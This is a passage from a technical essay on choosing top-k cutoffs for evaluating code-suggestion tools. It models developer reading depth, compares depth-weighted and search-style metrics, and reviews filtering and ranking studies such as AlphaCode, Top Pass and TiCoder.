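These costs and benefits suggest a simple rule for how far a developer should read. Let *c* be the time it takes to read and judge one more suggestion, *V* the time that a correct one saves, and *h* the chance that the next one is correct, given that all the previous ones were wrong. As in the earlier comparison of patches with tokens, the next suggestion is worth reading only while

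*hV* > *c*.

If *h* falls with each failure, the developer only needs to consider whether the next suggestion is worth reading, because if it isn't, the ones after it aren't either.

How fast *h* falls depends on what the developer believes about the tool. Suppose each suggestion for this task is correct with the same unknown probability *p*, and the developer starts out considering every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). The chance of *m* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*m*, so failures make low values of *p* more plausible. Averaging *p* with these weights gives

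*h* = ∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*m* d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^*m* d*p* = 1/(*m* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. As an illustration, take *c* = 3 minutes and *V* = 20 minutes.

| Failures so far | Chance that the next is correct | Expected saving | Read the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 10.0 min | Yes |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6.7 min | Yes |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5.0 min | Yes |
| 3 | 1/5 | 4.0 min | Yes |
| 4 | 1/6 | 3.3 min | Yes |
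| 5 | 1/7 | 2.9 min | No |

The developer reads up to five suggestions and then stops. These numbers are invented, so the match with the survey answers is not evidence for a cutoff of five.

With this prior, the developer keeps reading while *m* is less than *V*/*c* − 2, so the stopping point depends only on the ratio of *V* to *c*. The following values are also illustrative.

| Situation | *c* | *V* | Suggestions worth reading |
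|---|---|---|---|
| Token whose name the developer knows | 0.5 s | 2 s | 2 |
| Token whose name the developer would have to look up | 0.5 s | 15 s | 28 |
| Small patch | 3 min | 20 min | 5 |
| Large patch for an ordinary bug | 15 min | 1 h | 2 |
| Large patch for a bug that would take half a day | 15 min | 4 h | 14 |

The size of suggestions therefore doesn't determine how many are worth reading. A developer might sensibly scan 28 names in one menu and only two in the next.

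The experiments give some idea of realistic values for *c*. Fakhoury's participants took 328 seconds to judge five short functions without TiCoder's tests, or about 66 seconds each. Cambronero's students spent 21% of their allotted time looking at patches, which in the 40-minute sessions comes to under two minutes per patch. They spent most of the rest understanding the bug, which doesn't count toward *c* if the developer would have to do it anyway to write a fix by hand.

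The rule can also be used to infer the ratio of time saved to checking time from how far people read. In a second experiment by Liang and colleagues, participants received a ranked list of suspected fault locations, and 11 of 20 said they wouldn't continue if the first three were wrong. Under the uniform prior, stopping after exactly three failures implies that a correct entry saves between four and five times as much time as it takes to check an entry.

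### What changes the stopping point

With a better tool, it can make sense to read fewer suggestions. Suppose a tool's suggestions are correct 95% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 5% of the time on the rest. The first suggestion is then correct with probability 0.73, compared with 0.50 under the uniform prior. But after a failure, the task is more likely to be a hard one, so *h* drops to 0.17 after one failure and 0.06 after two. With *c* = 3 and *V* = 20 minutes, the developer should stop after two suggestions instead of five. If current tools tend to be either right at once or wrong repeatedly, older survey answers may overstate how many suggestions are worth reading today.

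Instead of reading on or writing the code themselves, developers can also regenerate or repair code (*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, 2026). *V* should therefore be the time saved compared with the best alternative. If a clearer prompt would leave only eight minutes of work, *V* falls from 20 minutes to eight, and only the first suggestion is worth reading.

Wrong suggestions that provide hints have the opposite effect. The developer in the example should read eight suggestions if each wrong one saves a minute, but four if each misleads them and takes an extra minute. Later hints probably save less time than earlier ones, so eight is likely too high.

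The basic rule also assumes that the developer judges every suggestion correctly. Suppose instead that they accept 74% of correct suggestions and 51% of wrong ones, as in the assertion experiment, and that each accepted mistake costs ten minutes to repair later. The expected gain from reading one more is then

0.74*hV* − 0.51(1 − *h*) × 10 − *c*.

The developer may now have rejected a correct suggestion, so *h* falls more slowly, from 0.50 to 0.45 and then 0.40. The expected gain falls from 1.9 minutes to 0.8 and then just below zero, so the developer should read only two suggestions. In this example, poor judgement reduces the number of suggestions worth reading, even though the tool is no worse.

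### Near-duplicate suggestions

The calculation of *h* treats each suggestion as a new attempt, but tools often suggest the same fix more than once. Two of the five patches that Cambronero's students received for the image library disabled the same branch in different ways. A developer who understood why one was wrong could have ruled out the other, so the list contained only four different fixes. A suggestion that behaves exactly like a rejected one has no chance of being correct, and its failure adds no information about the tool.

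The harm from repeated suggestions depends on how quickly the developer recognises them. Suppose half of the suggestions after the first repeat one that has already failed. If recognising a repeat takes the full three minutes, the developer in the example should give up after two different suggestions have failed. If it takes half a minute, they should give up after four, and if it takes no time, after five, as before.

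Suggestions that only look alike are harder to handle, because a small difference can matter. Many of the patches in Cambronero's study differed by a single condition, and students switched back and forth more often between patches that were more alike. If the first suggestion gets only one detail wrong, a close variant may be more likely to be correct than an unrelated suggestion. But a close variant is probably wrong too if the whole approach is wrong.

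Wang, Zhao and colleagues built iFix, a repair interface that groups similar patches and shows the developer one from each group. The developer can explore the rest of the group if that patch looks promising, or exclude the whole group if it looks completely wrong. In their example, a repair tool generated 33 patches that passed the tests for one bug, and the patch marked as correct was sixth. The second patch was the same except that it lacked the Java keyword `final`, which prevents later changes to a variable and makes no difference to the result here. If the evaluator accepted only the sixth patch, top-5 accuracy for this bug would be 0, although a developer who chose the second would have fixed it.

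## Setting an evaluation cutoff from reading depth

The simplest way to set a cutoff from evidence about reading depth is to stop counting at the depth few developers exceed. Ciniselli and colleagues reasoned this way when they advised researchers to count at most five suggestions, since only 5% of their respondents would read a sixth. If 5% of developers read past the fifth suggestion, this rule can understate a tool's success by at most five percentage points, and usually by much less, because it ignores later suggestions.

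The rule does not prevent the opposite error. Top-5 accuracy gives full credit to a correct suggestion in fifth place, although 56% of the same respondents would have stopped by the third. Zhang, Park and Moffat (2009), in *Click-based evidence for decaying weight distributions in search effectiveness metrics*, make the same point about precision at five, the share of the first five web search results that are relevant. Using this score implies that a relevant page is equally useful anywhere in the first five places and useless in sixth. Top-5 accuracy would describe developers' success exactly if they all read five suggestions, but the survey respondents would stop at different depths.

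### Weighting each rank by its readers

A better score takes the spread into account. Call the number of suggestions a developer would read before giving up, if none of them were right, the developer's limit. (A developer with a limit of ten may still accept the first suggestion and read no further.) Let *s*_d be the share of developers whose limit is *d*, and let *A*_d be top-*d* accuracy. A developer with limit *d* succeeds whenever the first correct suggestion is among the first *d*, which happens on a share *A*_d of tasks. Averaging over developers gives

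expected success = Σ_d *s*_d *A*_d.

The same number can be calculated rank by rank. Let *h*_r be the share of tasks on which the first correct suggestion is in place *r*, so that *A*_d = *h*_1 + … + *h*_d. Substituting this into the formula produces one term, *s*_d *h*_r, for every pair in which *r* is no greater than *d*. Collecting the terms by rank instead of by depth gives

Σ_d *s*_d *A*_d = Σ_r *h*_r (*s*_r + *s*_(r+1) + …) = Σ_r *h*_r *R*_r,

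where *R*_r is the share of developers whose limit is at least *r*, in other words the share who would reach that rank. Each first correct suggestion therefore counts in proportion to the developers who would get to it. Carterette (2011), in *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility*, proves the equivalent result for search engines, where every relevant document a user reads adds to the total. For code, a second correct suggestion usually adds nothing, so only the first one counts here.

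The formula assumes that developers read from the top, recognise correct code and have reading limits unrelated to where the correct suggestion is. If the last assumption is false, the result can be far off. Suppose the correct suggestion comes first on half of all tasks and fifth on the other half. Developers who read one suggestion on the first kind of task and five on the second always succeed. If they instead read five on the first kind and one on the second, they succeed half the time. The formula gives 75% in both cases, because it uses only the overall distribution of limits (half are one and half are five) and the overall top-1 and top-5 accuracy (50% and 100%). An evaluator who suspects such a pattern should calculate the score separately for each kind of task, using the limits measured for that kind.

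### Two systems that change places

The following example is invented apart from the survey shares. Assume that 56% of developers read three suggestions, 39% read five and 5% read ten. (The survey doesn't say how far the last group would read.) Two systems have these results:

| System | Top-3 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 52% | 54% | 51.0% |
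| B | 44% | 56% | 68% | 49.9% |

For A, expected success is 0.56 × 50 + 0.39 × 52 + 0.05 × 54 = 50.98. For B, it is 0.56 × 44 + 0.39 × 56 + 0.05 × 68 = 49.88. B scores higher at both of the larger cutoffs, by 14 points at ten, but the average developer does slightly better with A.

B puts its first correct suggestion in fourth or fifth place on 12% of tasks. Only 44% of developers read that far, so these tasks add 5.3 points to B's expected success instead of 12. On another 12% of tasks, B's first correct suggestion is in places six to ten, where 5% of developers look, so these tasks add 0.6 points. Top-5 accuracy overstates B's expected success by about six points and A's by only one, because A rarely puts its first correct suggestion in fourth or fifth place.

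However, A's lead is fragile. In percentage points, it equals 6 − 10*q* − 10*t*, where *q* is the share of developers who reach the fourth suggestion and *t* is the share who reach the sixth. A leads when *q* + *t* is below 60%. The sum is 49% here, but with only 80 respondents, the share who would stop at three could plausibly be as low as 45%. That would raise *q* to 55%, and the systems would tie.

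The larger problem is that some of the 56% would read only one or two suggestions, and the survey has no figure for how many. The outcome then depends on top-1 and top-2 accuracy, which aren't in the table. Suppose they are 30% and 42% for A, and 36% and 41% for B.

| Assumed limits | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 56% read three, 39% five, 5% ten | 51.0% | 49.9% |
| 45% read three, 50% five, 5% ten | 51.2% | 51.2% |
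| 10% read one, 46% three, 39% five, 5% ten | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| 20% read one, 16% two, 20% three, 39% five, 5% ten | 45.7% | 47.8% |

B overtakes A if one developer in ten stops after the first suggestion. With different top-1 results, the same change would have increased A's lead. An evaluator with these data should report that B is better for developers who read one suggestion or at least five, that A is better for those who read two or three, and that the survey data are not enough to determine which system is better overall.

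### The same idea in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked on this problem for decades. *Rank-biased precision*, which Moffat and Zobel (2008) introduced in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, assumes that every user looks at the first result and then goes from each result to the next with the same probability *p*, called persistence. The share of users who reach rank *r* is therefore *p*^(r−1), and the average number of results read is 1/(1 − *p*). The score is

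RBP = (1 − *p*) Σ_r *rel*_r *p*^(r−1),

where *rel*_r is 1 if the result in place *r* is relevant and 0 otherwise. As *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) explains, ordinary precision gives the user a fixed reading budget, while rank-biased precision gives the user a fixed level of persistence.

Zhang and colleagues consider *p* = 0.8 realistic for web search, which means users read about five results on average. This differs from a cutoff of five because 20% of users would stop after the first result, 41% would reach the fifth and 11% would reach the eleventh.

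Rank-biased precision needs two changes to suit code suggestions. Its factor of (1 − *p*) makes the score the average rate at which a reader finds relevant results. With *p* = 0.8, a list whose only correct suggestion is in first place scores 0.2, even though every developer who recognises that suggestion has what they need. Removing the factor and counting only the first correct suggestion gives the expected success defined above, with *R*_r = *p*^(r−1).

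A single persistence value doesn't fit the survey of developers well either. In the survey, 56% stop by the third suggestion and 5% read past the fifth. Matching the first figure requires a *p* of about 0.76, but then 25% would read past the fifth. Matching the second requires a *p* of about 0.55, but then only 17% would read past the third, instead of 44%. The limits developers stated cluster at three and five. If an evaluator has the actual shares, using them is safer than fitting a curve.

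*Discounted cumulated gain* is an older measure from Järvelin and Kekäläinen's *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002). It grades each result, for example from 0 to 3, and reduces the grades of results further down the list because users are less likely to examine them. Järvelin and Kekäläinen thought dividing by the rank would reduce grades too steeply, so they divided by its logarithm and suggested changing the logarithm's base to represent more or less persistent users. The common version now divides the grade at rank *r* by log₂(*r* + 1). A normalised version divides the sum of these reduced grades by the sum for an ideal ranking, so a perfect score is 1.

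Carterette shows that this discount can be interpreted as the share of users who reach each rank. Mean reciprocal rank, a familiar metric in code completion, has a similar interpretation. It gives 1/*r* for a first correct suggestion in place *r*, so it equals expected success if half of developers reach the second suggestion, a third reach the third, and so on. Averaging rank-biased precision's reading pattern over every persistence from 0 to 1 gives the same shares, so they might suit an evaluator who doesn't know how patient users are.

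The scores therefore differ mainly in how many readers they assume at each rank:

| Score | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Survey shares, as in the example | 100% | 100% | 44% | 44% | 5% | 5% |
| Rank-biased, *p* = 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% | 13% |
| Reciprocal rank | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
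| Discounted gain | 63% | 50% | 43% | 39% | 36% | 29% |

Two studies of search logs reached different conclusions about which of these curves is most realistic. Zhang and colleagues used about five million sessions from Microsoft's search engine in May 2006 and found that, among fixed weights, those of rank-biased precision fitted best. Carterette compared three of the curves with clicks from AOL's 2006 log and found that reciprocal rank fitted best. Both had to guess from clicks what people had read, and they used different methods. Search results are also short summaries of pages, and developers may not read patches or functions the same way.

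### Ten suggestions and sixty functions

*Discounted gain* has also been applied to code generation. *FRANC* (Siddiq, Casey and Santos, 2023) describes a system that generates ten suggestions, removes those that don't compile and moves those with detected security or quality problems down the list. The paper starts with a case in which GitHub Copilot's first suggestion left a database open to attack, while a safe version was in seventh place. A developer who read only five suggestions would not have seen the safe one.

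They evaluated the ranking by normalised discounted gain over all ten suggestions. A suggestion earned 0 if it didn't compile, 1 if it compiled but had a detected quality problem, 2 if it had no such problem but didn't do what the prompt asked, and 3 if it had no such problem and was correct. The ranking's average score rose by 0.0763 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a cutoff of ten because each model had generated ten suggestions, although the paper says engineers often focus on the first.

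Graded scoring can rank a less useful list higher. Siddiq and colleagues divide each list's total by about 13.63, the total for ten suggestions that all earn 3. A list with a correct, clean suggestion in first place and nine that don't compile therefore scores 3/13.63, or 0.22, while a list of ten clean programs that all do the wrong thing scores 0.67. Almost any developer who wants working code would find the first list more useful. Grades can capture the value of a near miss, but the evaluator has to decide how many near misses are worth one correct program, and here that decision is only implicit in the scoring formula.

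The paper also counts how often the first suggestion was correct and clean, which is easier to interpret than normalised gain, the headline score. For Java code from GPT-3.5, reranking raised this count from 18 of 37 prompts (49%) to 30 (81%), while normalised gain for the same prompts rose only from 0.58 to 0.67. For a developer who reads only one suggestion, reranking therefore helped much more than the headline score suggests. The sample included only prompts with at least one detected quality problem, so these figures don't describe GPT-3.5's Java code in general.

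*Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) reports several cutoffs instead. Its tools recommend existing functions that a developer should inspect after changing code. One tool monitors the running program to find which functions affect each other. Another searches the project's history for functions that developers have tended to change together. The researchers tested the tools on 50 past changes from ten projects and measured the share of the first 5, 20 and 60 recommendations that appeared on a list of relevant functions that two people had compiled by hand.

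| Functions inspected | Relevant, from running the program | Relevant, from project history |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 49% |
| 20 | 51% | 42% |
| 60 | 32% | 41% |

The order reverses between the cutoffs of 20 and 60, which a single cutoff would not have shown. Tavakoli and Alimadadi call their budgets realistic inspection scenarios but don't cite any measurement of how many functions developers inspect.

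Depth weights would show how much this matters. A developer who checks for side effects wants every relevant function, so it makes sense to count the relevant functions found, as in Carterette's version of the formula. Running the program finds about 10.2 relevant functions among the first 20, compared with 8.4 from history. Among the first 60, it finds 19.2, compared with 24.6 from history. If some developers inspect 20 functions and the rest inspect 60, history finds more relevant functions on average when more than a quarter inspect 60. A minority can decide the result here because developers who read further also find more. In the example with systems A and B, each developer could gain at most one success per task, so the 5% who read ten suggestions had little influence.

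### Choosing and reporting a cutoff

The choice of cutoff should start from what the tool shows. If it shows one suggestion and most developers never ask for another, the main cutoff should be one. If it shows a list, the evaluator should note whether each entry is a name, a line, a function or a patch, and how many entries fit on the screen. In *Users Versus Models*, Moffat, Thomas and Scholer (2013) tracked the eyes of 34 people using a search engine. The last result they looked at was unusually often the seventh, at the bottom of the screen, or the tenth, at the bottom of the page. A taller window might have changed how far they read, even if they were equally patient.

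The next step is to measure reading limits for that kind of suggestion in that display. For grey text with a "next" control, a log can approximate these limits. The quantity to estimate is the continuation probability, which *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) defines as the chance that someone who has inspected one item goes on to the next. To estimate a limit, the calculation should exclude people who have already accepted a suggestion.

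Suppose developers make 1,000 requests and accept the first suggestion 400 times. They ask for a second on 300 of the remaining 600 requests, accept it 90 times, and ask for a third on 84 of the other 210. The continuation probabilities are 300/600 and 84/210, or 50% and 40%. Multiplying them shows that developers would reach a third suggestion on about 20% of requests if the first two were wrong. They actually saw a third suggestion on only 8.4% of requests, because many had found what they wanted sooner. An evaluator who used 8.4% as the weight for third place would be penalising the tool for its earlier successes. (The calculation assumes that developers who accepted a suggestion would otherwise have been as patient as those who didn't. If they accept mostly on routine tasks, where they have little patience, 20% is too high.)

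For a menu that shows all its suggestions at once, the evaluator needs eye-tracking to measure reading depth, or an experiment that moves a known correct suggestion up or down the list. If neither is possible, survey answers about the same kind of suggestion are better than a guess, provided the evaluator tries a range of shares, as in the example above.

Because people differ so much, the evaluator should calculate how often each person or group reaches each rank, then average the results. In the eye-tracking study, the chance of looking at another result was about 75% on average, but the estimated starting values for individuals ranged from 57% to 99%. If two developers had constant chances of continuing at those two extremes, one would reach a fifth suggestion 11% of the time and the other 96%, for an average of 53%. Using their average continuation probability of 78% for both would give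 only 37%.

Once the limits are known, the evaluation should report top-*k* accuracy for every *k* from one up to the length of the longest list tested, so that anyone can apply their own weights. The list has to be long enough for the developers being modelled, because scoring only ten suggestions amounts to assuming that developers who read further would find nothing below the tenth.

The curve should also show its uncertainty. With 500 tasks, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, twice A's lead over B in the example. If both systems attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference. One way to account for uncertainty from both tasks and developers is to resample both at random with replacement, recalculate the difference in expected success, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results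 shows whether the data are sufficient to tell the systems apart.

Many papers will still need one headline number. Expected success is the best choice when reading limits are well measured. Otherwise, a sensible cutoff is the deepest rank that at least half of developers would reach. Top-*k* accuracy gives every rank a weight of 1 or 0, while the correct weight is the share of developers who reach it. If 44% reach the fourth suggestion, counting it in full makes its weight 0.56 too high and ignoring it makes its weight 0.44 too low, so ignoring it is the smaller error. For any rank that more than half of developers reach, counting it is the smaller error.

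Applied to the survey's percentages, this rule gives a cutoff of three, as long as at least 6% of all developers stop at exactly three suggestions. The cutoff could also be five, because the confidence interval allows for up to 55% of developers reaching the fourth suggestion. A paper about ranked lists of code that relies on this survey could reasonably use top-3 accuracy as its main score and also report top-1 and top-5 accuracy.

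Evaluators should name the main cutoff before they see the results. Otherwise, in the example, the developers of system A could choose top-3 accuracy and those of system B top-5, and both could cite the same survey. Naming the shares in advance matters just as much for a depth-weighted score, since a small change in them is enough to reverse the systems' ranking.

### Fixed cutoffs and changing tools

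Papers have good reason to keep reporting a conventional cutoff, because if each chose its own *k* or its own weights, nobody could compare this year's results with last year's. A full curve includes all the conventional cutoffs. But the need for comparison doesn't justify assuming that a conventional cutoff reflects how many suggestions developers read. Even with a shared *k*, results are less comparable than they seem when the suggestions differ in size.

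A stronger version of the objection is that a score may be meant to compare systems reliably rather than to predict what users gain, and deeper ranks can help with that. Carterette ranked 74 search systems twice, using relevance judgements from two groups of people. The two rankings agreed more closely for scores with discounted-gain weights (average correlation 0.86) than for scores with rank-biased weights (0.81), which give less credit to lower ranks. But on a task where each query had only a few relevant pages, the weight on lower ranks made almost no difference to how stable the rankings were. Code completion is more like that task, because most lists contain one right answer. An evaluator who wants a deep cutoff for stability should check that it makes the rankings more stable, and state that this is its purpose.

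Carterette also warns against giving too little weight to people who read far down. They may be few, but a search engine that fails them might lose them as users. Similarly, a developer who reads ten patches may have the worst bug. If a success is worth more to that developer, the evaluator can multiply the 5% share by its relative value. In the example, B scores higher only if successes for that group are worth more than about 2.6 times as much as other developers' successes.

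The other objection is that any measured depth will soon be out of date. Better tools can reduce the number of suggestions worth reading, and a new display can quickly change developers' habits. A depth-weighted score from 2023 may therefore be a poor reflection of users in 2026. The same is true of a top-5 score chosen because of a 2023 survey, though less obviously. If the paper published its whole curve, a later reader can quickly recalculate the score with new shares, without rerunning the old system.

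Reading depth can also differ between the systems being compared. Moffat and colleagues found that people became less likely to continue as they approached the number of useful pages they had expected to need, so what a system shows affects how far its users read. Developers who have learned that system B often has the answer in fourth or fifth place might start reading that far, and B's expected success would rise from 49.9% towards its top-5 accuracy of 56%. The evaluator can't predict this from weights measured on today's tool, and would have to give each system to a random half of developers for long enough that they learn where its correct suggestions tend to be, then measure their limits again.

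## When software checks the candidates before a developer sees them

A developer who reads three suggestions can still benefit from the hundredth candidate if software moves it into the top three. An evaluator of such a tool has to distinguish three counts: how many candidates the generator produces, how many the software checks, and how many a person sees. Papers use the letter k for all three, but how many suggestions a developer will read limits only the last.

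A large k is realistic for the first two counts if the check is reliable. Chen and colleagues generated 100 Codex-S candidates per problem and kept one. Choosing it by the unit tests instead of the model's own probabilities raised the success rate by 33 percentage points. The difference came entirely from the check, since both methods had 100 candidates to choose from.

### Filtering with the examples in the task

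A real tool wouldn't have those tests, but it may have a few examples from the task description. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, list results for a Codex model on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, with and without this kind of filter:

| Programs generated | Programs graded | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
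| 1 | 1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 1, after filtering | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| 1,000 | 5, after filtering | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| 1,000 | All | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

On the introductory problems, filtering and then grading one program achieved 89% of the gain from grading all 1,000. Choosing by probability had achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain on HumanEval. Grading five filtered programs instead of one added less than two points, so a developer with this filter would have had little reason to read past the first suggestion. (APPS has weak tests, so some of these successes are probably wrong programs.)

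### AlphaCode's ten submissions

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, generated up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. Its developers scored it with n@k, the share of problems solved when the system generates k samples and submits n of them to the hidden tests. Pass@k is the special case in which it submits all k. They chose n = 10 to imitate the penalties that contests impose for wrong submissions.

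AlphaCode chose its ten submissions in two steps. It first ran every program on the examples in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of the programs. This could still leave thousands, many of which did the same thing with different code. A second model wrote new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on them. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li, Choi and colleagues suggest that this order works because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many ways.

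For the largest model, the share of validation problems solved with ten submissions rose with the number of programs generated:

| Programs generated | Examples only | Examples and grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

At 100,000 programs, grouping added as many points as generating ten times as many programs. At 1,000 and 10,000, it added a little over half as many. When the researchers picked ten programs at random without a filter, generating more made no difference. Even with filtering and grouping, AlphaCode stayed far below pass@k, which means many correct programs were not among the ten picked.

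A server ran the ten submissions and nobody had to read them, so ten doesn't measure how many suggestions a developer will read. But n@k would suit a coding assistant well if n were the number of suggestions that developers read. A tool that generates 100 candidates for users who read three could report 3@100.

### Training a ranker for the first few places

Many tasks come without examples to run. For these, a tool can use a ranker, a model that reads the task and a candidate program and estimates whether the program is correct. An earlier system, CodeRanker, learned to classify programs as correct or wrong. A classifier can be accurate overall and still put a wrong program first, because most of its training teaches it to distinguish between programs ranked too low for any user to read.

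Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Top Pass*, trained a ranker for the top of the list instead. A list succeeds at k exactly when its highest-scored correct program outranks its k-th highest-scored wrong one. Training on that comparison alone would use very little of the data, so they compared many pairs. For the contest problems in CodeContests, they paired programs from the top 90% of the correct ones with programs from the top 50% of the wrong ones. The loss pushes the correct program's score above the wrong one's. They left out the worst programs because those are easy to recognise.

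They generated 200 programs per problem with the model DeepSeek-Coder and compared three orderings:

| First k programs | Random order | CodeRanker | Top Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 17.0% | 18.2% |

The paper calls these figures pass@k, but those for the two rankers are top-k accuracy. Top Pass gained 4.5 points over random order at k = 1 but only 1.8 at k = 10. Ranking therefore helps most when developers read few suggestions, and an evaluation at k = 10 would hide most of that benefit.

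The evidence that Top Pass beats CodeRanker is weaker than the paper's headline 32.9% relative improvement suggests. At k = 1, the difference is four of the test set's 165 problems. The published result is also the best of 20 training settings listed in the appendix, and the other 19 scored between 7.3% and 8.5%. But all 20 beat random order, and none did worse than CodeRanker.

On the simpler problems of MBPP, Top Pass raised the success rate at k = 1 from 68.7% to 69.2% but lowered it at k = 5 from 81.0% to 79.6%. A likely reason for the drop is that a ranker gives similar scores to similar programs, so its top five may all contain the same mistake, whereas five random programs are more varied. AlphaCode avoided this problem by submitting programs from different groups first.

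### Ranking by the developer's answers

TiCoder involves the developer in the check. Fakhoury and colleagues have a language model write both candidate programs and tests, and the tool shows the developer one test at a time. It chooses the test that splits the remaining programs most evenly, because with an even split, either answer eliminates half of them. If 40 programs pass a test and 60 fail it, the test scores 40/60, and a test that every program passes scores 0. The tool then ranks the remaining programs by how many of the generated tests they pass.

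The user study described earlier covered only three tasks. To test the ranking on more, the researchers generated 100 programs and 50 tests per problem and let the reference solution answer in place of a developer. With the model GPT-4-32k, the first program in the list was correct this often:

| Information used to choose | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (one random program) | 67.1% | 60.7% |
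| One yes-or-no answer | 81.6% | 76.1% |
| Five yes-or-no answers | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Five answers, with outputs supplied | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| Oracle with all 100 programs | 87.4% | 89.0% |

One answer achieved more than half of the oracle's gain on both benchmarks. (The paper's stated average gain of about 46 points after five answers, across all models, doesn't match its own table of results, where the average is about 33.5.)

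Running a test on the candidates also worked better than including it in the prompt. With one of the benchmark's own tests in the prompt, GPT-4-32k solved 78.3% of MBPP and 65.3% of HumanEval. Filtering removes every program that fails the test, while a model given the test in its prompt can still write a program that fails it.

These results are an upper bound because the simulated developer never makes a mistake, and a wrong answer removes every correct program. If a real developer answered each question wrongly 5% of the time, the success rate on HumanEval after one question would be 0.95 × 76.1%, or about 72%. After five questions it would be 0.95⁵ × 79.5%, or about 62%, which is hardly better than asking no questions. A second question would help only developers who are wrong less than 3% of the time. TiCoder's users therefore need few questions and a way to skip those they are unsure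 about.

### Weak tests and more samples

A filter's accuracy depends on its tests. Li, Choi and colleagues measured this on several datasets. From each, they took 50 problems that a small model had solved according to the tests and examined one passing program per problem by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
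| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, improved tests | 203.7 | 4% |

To improve the CodeContests tests, DeepMind altered existing inputs at random and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions agreed on the output. It also dropped problems that still had too few tests. Even then, 46% of the programs that passed were wrong or too slow.

The researchers add that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the false-positive rate. A simple model shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a sample is correct and *q* the chance that it is wrong but passes the tests. If the tool draws N samples and shows one of those that pass, it shows a program with probability 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^N. That program is wrong with probability *q*/(*p* + *q*), which doesn't depend on N. So drawing more samples doesn't make the shown program less reliable on a single task, but it makes the tool answer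 more often on hard tasks, where most passing programs are wrong.

Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.02, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01:

| Samples per task | Shows correct code | Shows wrong code | Shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 1.5% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 48.5% | 6.7% | 44.8% |
| 100 | 51.1% | 32.3% | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% |

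Going from 10 to 100 samples raises the rate of correct code by 2.6 percentage points and the rate of wrong code that passes the tests by 25.7. An evaluator who grades with the same weak tests would see the success rate rise from 55% to 83%. The developer would receive many more wrong programs, and the earlier experiments give little reason to expect people to catch them.

The tool can avoid much of this harm by counting how many samples pass. With 100 samples, about 52 pass on an easy task but about one on a hard task. If the tool shows code only when at least five samples pass, it shows correct code on 48.1% of tasks and wrong code on 2.2%. This works less well if the model makes the same mistake repeatedly, because many wrong programs can then pass too.

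Rankers can also get worse with more candidates. Lyu and colleagues found that as the number of candidates grew, CodeRanker placed more wrong programs at the top of the list. Weak tests can also harm a ranker's training by labelling wrong programs as correct. When the researchers removed tests until up to 70% of the positive labels were false, CodeRanker's results fell to slightly better than random order, while Top Pass's results barely changed.

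### Several attempts by a coding agent

Coding agents are language-model systems that edit files, run commands and return a finished change to a project. Several can now make more than one attempt at the same task. OpenAI added this option to its agent Codex in June 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*). In the announcement quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, OpenAI told users to explore the solutions and "pick the best approach". Users of the cloud version can request one to four attempts, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026) explains that Codex returns all of them for review, and that the user opens each with a separate command.

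Cursor has a command that gives one task to several models, each in its own copy of the project. The user picks a winner, and the command doesn't merge anything by itself. Emdash's *Best of N* describes a similar arrangement for agents from different companies. In Coder's Mux, a parent agent instead waits for the other runs to finish and synthesises the strongest result.

| Tool | Attempts at one task | Who chooses |
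|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | One to four | The user |
| Cursor | One for each model named | The user |
| Emdash | As many as the user selects | The user |
| Mux | Several | A parent agent |

The right score depends on the last column. If the user chooses among four attempts, pass@4 is the success rate of someone who reads all four and recognises a correct one whenever there is one. If a parent agent chooses, the evaluator should score only the result that the agent delivers. With Mux, pass@k isn't an upper limit on the agent's success rate, because a parent agent that combines parts of several attempts could produce a correct change when no single attempt was correct. Pass@k also assumes repeated draws from one generator, so it doesn't fit when the attempts come from different models. The evaluator would then have to run that combination of models and count the tasks on which at least one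 succeeds.

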